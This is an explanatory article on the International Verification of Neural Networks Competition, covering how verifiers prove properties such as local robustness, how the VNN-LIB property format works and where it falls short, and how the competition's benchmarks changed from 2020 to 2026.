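# What VNN-COMP asks neural network verifiers to prove, and what the VNN-LIB format can express

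## What a neural network verifier is asked to prove

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held yearly since 2020, is a contest between programs that try to prove or refute statements about trained neural networks. A typical statement is that no small change to a certain photograph will alter the label an image classifier gives it, or that a collision-avoidance network will never output "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Researchers call these statements properties and the programs verifiers.

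Verifiers are asked for proof because neural networks are well known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that differ from ordinary ones by a tiny, perhaps imperceptible amount yet change the output a great deal. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023), an overview by organisers of the contest, starts from this problem. A network can do well on thousands of test images and still have adversarial examples close to many of them.

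### Properties, queries and verdicts

Once trained, a neural network is a fixed function that takes a list of numbers and returns another. A classifier for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, takes 3,072 numbers and returns one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The input passes through layers of neurons to produce the output. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through an activation function. The competition's networks usually use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z). A neuron is called "active" if z is positive and passes through unchanged, and "inactive" if z is negative and becomes 0. The rest of a simple ReLU network is linear arithmetic, so fixing which neurons are active reduces the whole network to one linear formula.

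A property consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet. Write N for the network, P for the input condition and Q for the output condition. The property is then:

*For every input x: if x meets P, then N(x) meets Q.*

Verifiers work on the negation of this, the query:

*Is there an input x that meets P while N(x) fails Q?*

Such an input is a counterexample. The verdict is "sat" (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists, which means the property is false, and "unsat" if none exists, which means the property holds. These terms come from logic solvers. An unsat verdict covers only the inputs that P allows, so a network proved robust around one photograph may not be robust around another.

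A verifier may also report "unknown" or reach its time limit. Neither outcome shows whether the network satisfies the property, which may be true but hard to prove, or false with a counterexample that is hard to find.

An outsider can check a sat verdict by running the network on the counterexample and looking at the output, but an unsat verdict comes with no evidence that is as easy to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers' report on the latest edition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), names checkable proofs of unsat as a longer-term goal, not a current requirement.

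### A small network worked through

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

The property is that y never exceeds 1.5, so the query is whether any x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 make y greater than 1.5. A person can see that the property holds, because y is the distance between the two inputs and that distance is at most 1, but a verifier has to work this out from the weights alone.

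Random sampling cannot prove the property. A million random inputs would all give y at most 1, but infinitely many inputs would remain untried. Sampling can also miss violations. If the limit were 0.99, the property would be false, because the input (1, 0) gives y = 1. The violating inputs form two small triangles in opposite corners of the input square, which together cover one ten-thousandth of it, so a thousand random samples would miss both about nine times in ten. An adversarial attack, which follows the network's gradients towards a violation, would probably find one at once. Many verifiers begin with such an attack because a single violation settles the query as sat. If the attack finds none, the query remains undecided, as Brix and colleagues point out. One tool in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, does report unsat based on sampling and optimisation when the outputs it has found stay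 clear of a violation. Its own description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. A verifier is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true.

To say something about every input at once, verifiers compute guaranteed limits. This is bound propagation: from limits on one layer's values the program derives limits on the next layer's, until it reaches the output. The simplest version uses plain intervals. For the lower limit of a weighted sum, it pairs each positive weight with the lower limit of its input and each negative weight with the upper limit; for the upper limit, it does the reverse. In the example:

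1. x1 − x2 is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0 = 1. The same limits hold for x2 − x1.
2. ReLU turns everything below 0 into 0, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum y lies between 0 and 2.

The result is correct but doesn't prove the property, because 2 is above 1.5. In fact, y cannot reach 2, because both hidden neurons would have to equal 1, which would require x1 to exceed x2 by 1 and x2 to exceed x1 by 1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it lets each neuron take any value in its range, regardless of the other neuron's value.

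This looseness compounds in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured it on digit classifiers from the 2022 competition by using intervals instead of a tighter method for some of the intermediate limits. The limits on the outputs shifted by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in one with six. The looseness also depends on how a network is trained. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, accepted that interval bounds can be weak in general, but trained networks so that the bounds were tight.

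The way out for the small network is to split the query in two.

In case 1, x1 − x2 is at least 0, so the first neuron is active and h1 = x1 − x2, which lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's input is at most 0, so h2 = 0. Therefore y is at most 1.

*Case 2: x1 − x2 is below 0.* Then h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1, which is at most 1, so y is at most 1.

Every allowed input falls under one of the cases, and neither case contains a violation. The query is unsat and the property is proved.

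This is a small example of branch and bound. The verifier bounds the query and, if the bounds do not settle it, splits the query into smaller ones and bounds each of those. It drops every branch whose bounds rule out a violation and splits the others again. The search ends with unsat when no branch is left, with sat when some branch yields a real counterexample, or with a timeout. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several earlier verifiers, originally presented as logic solvers, were all versions of this procedure. The verifiers differed in how they chose the next branch, split it and computed the bounds.

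Bunel and colleagues also recast the query as a minimisation problem. If the minimum is positive, the property holds, and the size of the minimum is the margin by which it holds. In the example, the quantity to minimise is 1.5 − y. Intervals show only that it is at least −0.5, which does not settle whether the property holds. After the split, the lower bound rises to 0.5, which proves that it does.

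A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of x1 at 0.5 lowers the interval limit on y to 1.5 in each half, which is just low enough to prove the property. This works well for a network with two or five inputs, but 3,072 inputs have too many ranges to cut, so verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. The CROWN family of methods bounds each neuron's ReLU with one straight line above and another below, instead of an interval. For a sum z between l and u, with l negative and u positive, Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the upper line as u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1 this is (z + 1)/2, so h1 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. Because both bounds are written in terms of the same inputs, the inputs cancel when the bounds are added. This leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting.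 The bounds are still approximate. At z = 0 the upper line is at 0.5 while the ReLU is 0, and across many layers such gaps add up until splitting becomes necessary again.

### Complete and incomplete methods

Bound propagation alone is incomplete. Any proof it finds is valid, but when its bounds are too loose it returns "unknown". A complete method, given enough time, returns sat or unsat on every query. Branch and bound over ReLU neurons is complete because it can split only finitely many times. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear, and the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

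Checking every case quickly becomes impractical, because a network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. The collision-avoidance networks verified in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) have 300 such neurons each, which is small by current standards, but 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The query is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm answers every such query in polynomial time. *Reluplex* announced the NP-completeness result, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired gaps in the proof, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that the result holds even with one input and four neurons per layer. Verifiers are still usable in practice because good bounds close most branches early. *Incremental Neural Network Verification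 via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how bounds on one branch also often force other neurons into one state, which further reduces the number of cases, as happened above when fixing h1 as active left h2 at 0.

The 2026 results give a rough idea of how much the more complex methods add. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which runs an adversarial attack, then tries linear bounds, and then stops. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adds branch and bound, among other methods. In the tables of Ladner and colleagues for the competition's main track, SuperSimple has 1,007 sat answers (counterexamples found) to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 unsat answers (proofs that none exist) to the winner's 1,982. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the organisers count it on 17 benchmarks,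 against 24 for the winner. Still, the results suggest that a simple attack finds most of the counterexamples that any tool finds, and that proving there are none is the harder part.

### How the competition works

Academic researchers run VNN-COMP, and most of them build verifiers themselves. Its website lists Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University as general chairs for 2026, along with other chairs for evaluation, benchmarks and the report. Johnson, Bak and at least three other organisers were also on teams that entered tools that year.

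The organisers present the results each summer at a specialist meeting. In 2026 this was the Symposium on AI Verification in Lisbon, held beside the International Conference on Computer-Aided Verification (CAV), which covers methods for proving software and hardware correct. Teams compete remotely before the meeting, according to *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026). That year the organisers collected benchmarks from April to June, settled the rules in May, and received the tools by mid-July. Eleven teams entered thirteen tools, with Stony Brook and Vanderbilt submitting two each.

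Each instance in the competition consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one classifier with a hundred images to check. The network is provided in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models. The property is provided in a separate VNN-LIB text file, which describes the counterexample to look for.

Benchmark proposers supply these files and set the time limits. They may be university groups or companies, such as the aerospace firm Collins, and since 2022 they have not had to enter a tool themselves. According to the competition's website, they should also provide a script that generates new instances from a random seed, which makes it harder for teams to prepare for the exact questions. Tool authors supply the verifier and scripts that install it and run it on an instance automatically. They also vote on which benchmarks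 go into the main track, and their tools earn points for correct answers.

The time limits for all instances in a benchmark may total at most six hours, which proposers divide very differently. In 2026, a benchmark on a large image network had 18 instances with time limits of about 20 minutes each, while one on sentence classifiers had 1,080 instances with limits of 20 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues list two benchmarks that exceed the six-hour maximum, with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours.

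In 2020 VNN-COMP was a friendly comparison with no winner. Each team ran its tool on its own machine, and the running times could not be compared because, according to Brix and colleagues, the machines had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 gigabytes of memory. Since 2021 the organisers have run every tool themselves on rented Amazon cloud machines of roughly equal price. In 2026 they offered one machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and two with fewer processors and a graphics card. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on the newer machine with a graphics card, and the other three ran on the machine without one. The sponsors SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the computing.

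## How the first version of VNN-LIB writes a property

A VNN-LIB file names the variables of a query and lists the conditions they must meet. The competition has used the format since 2021. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) contains the description that later papers cite as version 1.0. By then benchmark authors had written many files and tool authors had written parsers, so the standard had to follow existing practice.

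The syntax comes from SMT-LIB, the common language of SMT solvers. These general-purpose logic programs take a formula built from "and", "or" and arithmetic and look for values that make it true, much as a verifier does with a query. SMT-LIB puts each operation in brackets with the operator first, so `(>= X_0 0.5)` means X_0 is at least 0.5.

An SMT-LIB file normally contains the whole problem, but a VNN-LIB file leaves out the network, which the verifier reads from a separate ONNX file. An SMT solver that read only the VNN-LIB file could pick any input and output values that met the conditions, even if the network would never produce those outputs from those inputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes this separation as deliberate, because it lets verifiers work on the same ONNX file that engineers deploy.

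### A complete file

Take a classifier with two inputs and two outputs, a slight variation on the network worked through earlier:

- y0 = max(0, x1 − x2) + 0.1
- y1 = max(0, x2 − x1)

At the point (0.6, 0.4) the scores are 0.3 and 0, so the answer is class 0. The property to check is local robustness: the answer stays class 0 when each input moves by at most 0.1. The complete VNN-LIB file is:

```
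; the two numbers that go into the network
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)

; the two scores that come out of it
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

; allowed inputs: a box of radius 0.1 around (0.6, 0.4)
(assert (>= X_0 0.5))
(assert (<= X_0 0.7))
(assert (>= X_1 0.3))
(assert (<= X_1 0.5))

; forbidden output: class 1 scores at least as high as class 0
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
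```

Lines that start with a semicolon are comments. Each `declare-const` line introduces one unknown number (SMT-LIB calls it a constant because it has a single value, which the solver has to find). Input names start with X and output names start with Y. The numbering starts at zero, so x1 and x2 in the formulas are X_0 and X_1 in the file. The pixel values of a 32 by 32 colour image are numbered in a single sequence from X_0 to X_3071, without separate indices for row, column or colour channel.

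Each `assert` line adds a condition, and all the conditions must hold at once. The first four lines form the input condition, and the last describes an output that would break the property.

This query is easy to settle by hand. The margin of class 0 over class 1, y0 − y1, is (x1 − x2) + 0.1 when x1 is larger and 0.1 − (x2 − x1) when x2 is larger. These expressions are equal, so the margin is x1 − x2 + 0.1 everywhere. In a box of radius e around (0.6, 0.4), the margin is smallest at the corner where x1 = 0.6 − e and x2 = 0.4 + e, where it equals 0.3 − 2e.

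At radius 0.1, the smallest margin of y0 over y1 is 0.1, so no allowed input makes y1 reach y0. The query is therefore unsat, and the property holds. Interval arithmetic alone proves this, because it shows that y0 is at least 0.1 and y1 is exactly 0.

For radius 0.2, only the four bounds change, to 0.4 and 0.8 for X_0 and to 0.2 and 0.6 for X_1. The worst margin is now −0.1, at the corner (0.4, 0.6), where y0 = 0.1 and y1 = 0.2. This corner is a counterexample, so the query is sat.

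At radius 0.15 the two scores tie in the worst corner. The file above uses `>=`, which counts the tie as a violation, so in exact arithmetic the property fails. It would hold if the file used `>` instead.

### The file describes the counterexample

Under the competition's rules, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, a specification defines a counterexample, so whoever writes the file must negate the desired output condition by hand. For example, to check that class 0 scores higher than class 1, they write on the last line that class 1 scores at least as high as class 0.

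A file that omits the negation is still valid, but the verdict is misleading. Suppose the last line were `(assert (>= Y_0 Y_1))`. The centre point (0.6, 0.4) meets that condition, so the verdict would be sat at every radius, and the competition's tables would list a robust network as falsified. Worse, a network that gave the wrong class for every input in the box would get the verdict unsat and be listed as verified.

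Some specialists write properties the other way round. Demarchi and colleagues define the output condition as a safe zone that the network must stay inside. Their example is a cruise-control network that takes the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, and returns an acceleration. The property bounds the three inputs and requires the acceleration to lie between −3 and 1. If these constraints were copied line by line into a competition file, a verifier would search for any traffic situation in which the network behaves properly. To make it search for a violation, the file must require an acceleration below −3 or above 1.

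*TorchVNNLIB* (Ma, 2026), a blog post about a tool that converts VNN-LIB files to a faster binary format, explains a sample file in the same way, as requiring the first output to be at least the second for all inputs within the bounds. The competition would treat that file as a search for one input where the first output is at least the second. The tool can still be correct because it copies the inequalities unchanged, but a reader who learned the format from the post would write the property itself where the format expects its negation.

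### Ands, ors and a third class

Suppose the classifier gains a third class whose score is always 0.15. The centre point still belongs to class 0, with 0.3 against 0 and 0.15. A counterexample is now an input where class 1 or class 2 catches up, so the file needs a line declaring Y_2 and a new output condition:

```
(declare-const Y_2 Real)

(assert (or
  (and (>= Y_1 Y_0))
  (and (>= Y_2 Y_0))))
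```

At radius 0.1 this query is sat. The input (0.5, 0.5) gives scores of 0.1, 0 and 0.15, so class 2 has the highest. The conditions are joined by "or" because two separate `assert` lines would require classes 1 and 2 both to score at least as high as class 0 on the same input. Class 1 never does so in this box, so the verdict would be unsat despite the counterexample. Each further class adds one branch, so a classifier with ten classes needs nine.

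Some properties need "and" instead. If a collision-avoidance property forbids the advice "clear of conflict", a counterexample is an input for which that advice beats each of the other four, so four conditions must all hold.

SMT-LIB allows "and" and "or" to nest to any depth. The competition restricted this to disjunctions of conjunctions, which are lists of alternatives, each with conditions that must all hold. Ladner and colleagues note that both the input and the output side may take this form, so one file can cover several separate boxes of inputs. The restriction suits verifiers because each alternative is an ordinary query with a fixed set of inequalities, and the tool can work through them one at a time. The file is sat as soon as one alternative is sat, and unsat only when all of them are unsat.

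Most files are simpler still. Ma sorted 1,000 properties from 23 benchmarks of the 2024 competition by their structure:

| Structure of the file | Properties |
|---|---|
| One box of inputs, one list of output conditions | 580 |
| One box of inputs, alternative output conditions | 245 |
| Several boxes of inputs, one list of output conditions | 92 |
| Several boxes of inputs, alternative output conditions | 34 |
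| Alternatives that each combine a box with output conditions | 21 |
| Anything more complex | 28 |

### What the standard left undefined

Version 1.0 has no formal grammar, so no set of rules settles whether a given file is valid. Roy and colleagues report that tool authors therefore implemented incompatible variants. Even variable names were not settled. Demarchi and colleagues require the names in the property to match the identifiers in the ONNX file, whereas in the competition X and Y stand for the inputs and outputs whatever names the network uses. The sample version 1.0 query that Roy and colleagues print has no declarations and uses the name X0, while Ma's converter looks for X_0.

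For inputs with several dimensions, the 2023 paper permits two notations. The recommended one keeps the element's position, so X_1-2 is the element in row 1 and column 2. The other gives each element a single number, as the competition does. The paper calls this numbering row-major, which means it goes along the first row, then the second, and so on, but the paper's formula goes down the columns first. In a grid with two rows and three columns, the second element of the top row is X_1 by the description and X_2 by the formula. A programmer who followed the formula would attach the bounds to the wrong pixels.

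The format also has no number types. Every variable in the example is a `Real`, an exact real number, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. The format provides no way to specify which of the two the verifier should reason about. A later section explains how this affects the verdicts.

The first version of VNN-LIB also has no formal semantics, a definition of the exact mathematical question that a file expresses. Such a definition would have settled whether a file describes the counterexample or the desired behaviour. Roy and colleagues point out that without one, nobody can prove that a verifier, or a program that generates VNN-LIB files, is correct. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in ONNX, the format that describes the networks. They report in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that ONNX defines some operations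 only loosely. Its documentation covers convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence: the operator takes an input and a filter "and computes the output".

Version 1.0 also assumes one network, applied once, with one input tensor and one output tensor (a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions). This rules out many useful properties. To show that a loan-scoring network never lowers its score when income rises, a verifier has to compare the network's outputs for two applicants. To show that a compressed network agrees with the original, it has to compare both networks' outputs on the same input. A property also cannot mention hidden neurons, because they have no names in the file.

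The usual workaround is to merge the networks, or several copies of one network, into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that engineers then verify a different file from the one they deploy. The merged file also doesn't record that two parts are identical, so the verifier cannot reuse the bounds of one copy for the other. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a successor with a grammar, number types, a semantics and support for several networks.

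### Whether version 1.0 allowed arithmetic

The sources disagree about whether version 1.0 could express conditions that contain sums, such as "y0 + y1 is at least 1". Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0.

The 2023 paper supports Roy and colleagues only by omission. It adopts SMT-LIB for properties and calls it expressive enough for robustness and more complex specifications. SMT-LIB has both addition and multiplication, and the paper neither lists the permitted operators nor rules out arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues more specifically place VNN-LIB within quantifier-free linear real arithmetic, a part of SMT-LIB that includes sums of variables with constant weights. On that reading, `(assert (>= (+ Y_0 Y_1) 1.0))` was always valid.

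For the competition, Stanley Bak wrote an example parser that teams could call through a function named `read_vnnlib_simple`. David Shriver later published a Python package, *vnnlib*, as a replacement. According to its documentation, the package supports a superset of what Bak's parser supported, and this wider coverage makes it slower on some large files. So the example parser accepted only part of the language, although the documentation does not list what was missing.

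Ma's converter gives a better idea of ordinary files. It has a fast route for comparing a variable with a number or one output with another, and a slower general parser that also accepts weighted sums. The fast route handled 972 of the 1,000 properties from 2024. The other 28 had nested logic, non-standard operators or unusual conditions, so sums must have been rare. Even this converter stores the input condition as a plain box and the output condition as inequalities over the outputs alone. It cannot store a condition that links an output to an input, which SMT-LIB would also allow.

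Roy and colleagues are therefore right about the language. The statement by Ladner and colleagues is accurate only as a description of practice, because a benchmark author who wrote a sum could not rely on every tool to read it. It was safer to add a network layer that computed the sum and then put a simple bound on its output, as a later section explains. The 2023 text does not specify whether a condition could multiply two variables. SMT-LIB as a whole allows it, but the linear fragment does not.

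### Generating the files from readable specifications

The example file has nine lines, excluding comments. A robustness file in the same style for a network with n inputs and m outputs has 3n + m + 1 lines: one declaration per variable, two bounds per input and one output condition. Cordeiro and colleagues' example image network has 792 inputs and ten classes, so its file would have 2,387 lines, consistent with their estimate of "a couple of thousand". Although the property can be written in one line of mathematics, the file would be impractical to write by hand, and a mistake in it would be hard to spot.

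CoCoNet is a graphical editor that Demarchi and colleagues presented together with the standard. The user assembles or imports a network, enters bounds in a form, and saves an ONNX file and a property file, but still works with individual inputs and outputs. VNN-COMP recommends CoCoNet and Shriver's parser on its website.

Other researchers let the user state the property at a higher level and have a program generate the low-level query. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) addresses the problem that verifiers had almost no input format in common. Reluplex and Neurify had properties built into their code, and several other tools expected calls from Python, each in a different way. To test one property with several verifiers, users had to rewrite it several times.

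DNNV reads properties written in a small language based on Python. In one example, the user loads a photograph from a clothing dataset and requires that the highest-scoring class stay the same for every image within a chosen distance. The specification also includes the preprocessing, which subtracts 0.2860 from the pixel brightness and divides the result by 0.3530, so a change of 0.1 in brightness becomes a change of about 0.283 in the network's input. A raw query would contain only the converted numbers, so a reader could not easily tell what size of change the author intended.

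DNNV then negates the property, as a person writing a VNN-LIB file would have to. In the extended version of the paper, Shriver and colleagues give the example of a requirement that if the network classifies an image as a coat, the score for "pullover" must not be lower than the score for "sneaker". The negation is that there is some image that the network classifies as a coat and for which "pullover" scores lower than "sneaker". DNNV rewrites the negated property as a list of alternatives, turns each into a separate problem, and converts these problems to a form the chosen verifier accepts. Of 223 combinations of verifier and benchmark that could in principle work, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 with it.

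Vehicle, a later tool, has its own specification language, which includes "for all" and "there exists". Its manual page *Verifying a specification* says that raw queries are very difficult to write or read, and that one property often has to be split into many queries in a way that is not obvious. Vehicle splits the property, records how the answers combine, and reports whether the property is true. An "and" inside a "for all" statement tends to increase the number of queries, because negation turns it into an "or".

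Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, explain why this translation is harder than it looks. People want to write properties in their own quantities, measured in units such as metres or radians, but a VNN-LIB file can only contain variables for the network's inputs and outputs. In their example, the user has two quantities, a0 and a1, and requires a0 to be positive. The network receives their sum and their difference. In SMT-LIB, the compiler could declare a0 as another unknown. For VNN-LIB, it has to solve the equations for a0, which gives a0 = 0.5 (X_0 + X_1), and then write the condition in terms of the inputs. The resulting condition contains arithmetic. The compiler now produces version 2.0 files.

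Solving such equations pixel by pixel would take too long for images, so the compiler replaces whole arrays at once where it can. Translation time then grew in proportion to the number of inputs in tests with 100 to 6,000 inputs. The compiler translated the full collision-avoidance specification, which has ten properties, into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds.

Cordeiro and colleagues give two further reasons for working at this level. The first is that robustness properties usually concern the images in some dataset, which may have millions of entries, and VNN-LIB cannot refer to a dataset. Vehicle and CAISAR, a similar platform, can. The second is that developers often train a network towards one goal and then verify a slightly different one, because they write the two down separately. This would not happen if programs derived both the training goal and the queries from a single specification.

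Vehicle still rejects any statement that puts "there exists" inside "for all", such as "for every output there is an input that produces it", because verifiers only search for a single set of values. The user must also trust the translation, since an error there would result in a proof of a different property from the one the user wrote. Daggitt and colleagues argue step by step that their method preserves the meaning of a specification, but they leave a formal proof to future work.

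## What the benchmarks have asked for, from 2020 to 2026

Most of the competition's questions concern local robustness. In 2026, local robustness accounted for half of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track and 70% of its 3,373 instances. The other benchmarks set limits on numerical outputs, check controllers, or test the verifiers themselves.

The organisers' reports group benchmarks by type of network (fully connected, convolutional, "complex") and leave the properties to the proposers' descriptions. To sort the benchmarks by property instead, go down this list and stop at the first class that fits:

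1. Verifier tests. The proposers built the instances to find out something about verifiers. Ladner and colleagues label these benchmarks "Verifier Test" or "Meta-Benchmark".
2. Controllers. The network steers or advises a vehicle or another physical system, or helps to show that such a controller is safe.
3. Local robustness. The property starts from a particular picture, sentence or file, and the network must classify it correctly, or still detect the object in it, under every change within some region.
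4. Output bounds and constraints. This class takes everything else. The network returns one or more numbers, and the property limits them or relates them to each other or to the inputs.

### The first three editions

The 2020 edition came before the shared property format. Its problems were the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks from *Reluplex* and classifiers for handwritten digits and small photographs. The benchmarks have therefore covered controllers and local robustness from the start. In 2021, twelve teams took part, and the image classifiers included residual networks, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the next few layers.

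By 2022 the competition also included benchmarks on output bounds. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists eleven tools and twelve scored benchmarks, counting a matched pair of residual networks as one. Seven of the twelve concern local robustness. Six of these use image classifiers, and the seventh, Carvana UNet, uses a network that marks which pixels of a photograph belong to a car.

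Four more benchmarks from 2022 concern numerical outputs:

- NN4Sys has networks that do jobs inside computer systems, such as finding records in a database.
- Collins RUL estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last.
- TLL Verify Bench has artificial networks with a special lattice structure.
- Reach Prob Density estimates probability densities.

NN4Sys and Collins RUL also added monotonicity, the requirement that an output moves in one direction as an input grows. The twelfth benchmark, RL Benchmarks, has small controller networks trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. ACAS Xu is missing from that year's scored list.

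### Turnover in 2023 and accumulation since

The largest break in the list came a year later. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, report seven tools and ten scored benchmarks, only four of which had been on the 2022 list: NN4Sys, Collins RUL, TLL Verify Bench and the large image classifier VGGNet16. ACAS Xu returned, and the other five were new:

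- cGAN checks a network that generates pictures of the road ahead.
- ml4acopf checks predictions for an electricity grid.
- ViT has vision transformers, which apply to images the architecture behind large language models.
- Traffic Signs Recognition has binarised networks, which restrict most or all of their weights to +1 and −1.
- Dist Shift distorts handwritten digits with a second network, where earlier benchmarks mostly changed pixels directly.

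The organisers also ran the tools, without awarding points, on most of the 2022 benchmarks and on four new ones. Three of the new benchmarks used object detectors, which find and label the things in a picture. The fourth, MetaRoom, used a classifier for indoor objects seen by a slightly moving camera.

Eight of the twelve benchmarks from 2022 were dropped. One of them, a set of large residual networks, came back in 2024. The later benchmark Relusplitter builds harder instances from three others (MNIST FC, OVAL21 and Cifar Bias Field). The remaining four are gone: Carvana UNet, Reach Prob Density, RL Benchmarks and the matched pair of residual networks. Carvana UNet was the competition's only benchmark on labelling an image pixel by pixel.

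Since then almost no benchmark has left the competition. In 2024 the organisers split it into a regular track, for benchmarks that at least half of the participating teams vote for, and an extended track, for any others that get at least one vote. Every benchmark has received at least one vote each year, so the organisers have scored them all. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) count eight tools, twelve regular benchmarks and eight extended ones in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The count of extended benchmarks may be one too low, because the winner scored 900 points in that track, where each benchmark is worth at most 100.

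All fourteen benchmarks introduced or scored in 2023 were on the 2024 list. The large residual networks returned as two separate benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with three networks in place of the original five. The four newcomers were:

- safeNLP, the first benchmark on language, which classifies sentences that people might put to a chatbot;
- CORA, which compares image classifiers that came out of three training methods;
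- LinearizeNN, which requires an aircraft-taxiing controller to stay close to a linear formula;
- LSNC, the first benchmark on whether a controller keeps a system stable, in this case a small drone.

Benchmarks built to test the verifiers themselves first appeared in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes three. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find, and Relusplitter rewrites old instances to make them harder to verify. The other two new benchmarks were MalBeWare, on malware classification, and cersyve, on networks that certify the safety of a controller. LSNC-ReLU replaced LSNC, using a small ReLU network to approximate the drone's motion instead of the original's sines and cosines.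 Eight teams submitted tools, and one withdrew during the evaluation.

All 25 benchmarks from 2025 ran again in 2026, along with five new ones. The table counts every scored benchmark, from both tracks when there were two. Benchmarks that a report doesn't describe are classified by their name or stated application.

| Edition | Tools ranked | Scored benchmarks | Local robustness | Output bounds and constraints | Controllers | Verifier tests |
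|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 | 7 | 25 | 13 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2026 | 13 | 30 | 14 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The 2026 row adds up to 29 because one new benchmark, Smart Turn Multimodal, has no description or name that makes its class clear.

The same five benchmarks have covered output bounds since 2023. Controller benchmarks have grown the most in proportion, from one to seven. The number of robustness benchmarks jumped between 2023 and 2024 partly because of scoring, since the four benchmarks that ran without points in 2023 were all robustness benchmarks.

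A benchmark can change between editions while keeping its name, so its results from different years may not cover the same problems. NN4Sys had six networks in 2022 and 2023. After its proposers added networks that choose the quality of a video stream, it had twelve in 2024 and 2025 and eleven in 2026. SoundnessBench had one type of network in 2025 and added a residual network in 2026.

### The regular track in 2026

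Ladner and colleagues count 24 benchmarks in the regular track, with 467 networks and 2,763 property files. Instances outnumber property files because one property can apply to several networks. ACAS Xu, for example, has 186 instances built from 45 networks and ten properties.

An overview table in the same report still lists seven of these benchmarks in the extended track, as in 2025. The statistics are right, because the winner earned 2,344 points in the regular track, which requires at least 24 benchmarks worth 100 points each.

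In the following table, "first used" is the year a benchmark entered the competition, with or without points.

| Class | Benchmark | Subject | First used | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | safeNLP | sentences put to chatbots | 2024 | 1,080 |
| | CIFAR-100 | photographs, 100 classes | 2022 | 200 |
| | TinyImageNet | photographs, 200 classes | 2022 | 200 |
| | ViT | photographs, vision transformers | 2023 | 200 |
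| | CORA | digits and photographs | 2024 | 180 |
| | MalBeWare | malware | 2025 | 150 |
| | MetaRoom | indoor objects, moving camera | 2023 | 100 |
| | Dist Shift | distorted digits | 2023 | 72 |
| | YOLO | object detection | 2023 | 72 |
| | Challenging Certified Training | photographs, networks trained for provable robustness | 2026 | 60 |
| | Traffic Signs Recognition | road signs, binarised networks | 2023 | 45 |
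| | VGGNet16 | photographs, very large network | 2022 | 18 |
| Output bounds and constraints | NN4Sys | databases and video streaming | by 2022 | 194 |
| | ml4acopf | electricity grids | 2023 | 69 |
| | Collins RUL | remaining life of aircraft parts | 2022 | 62 |
| | TLL Verify Bench | artificial lattice networks | 2022 | 32 |
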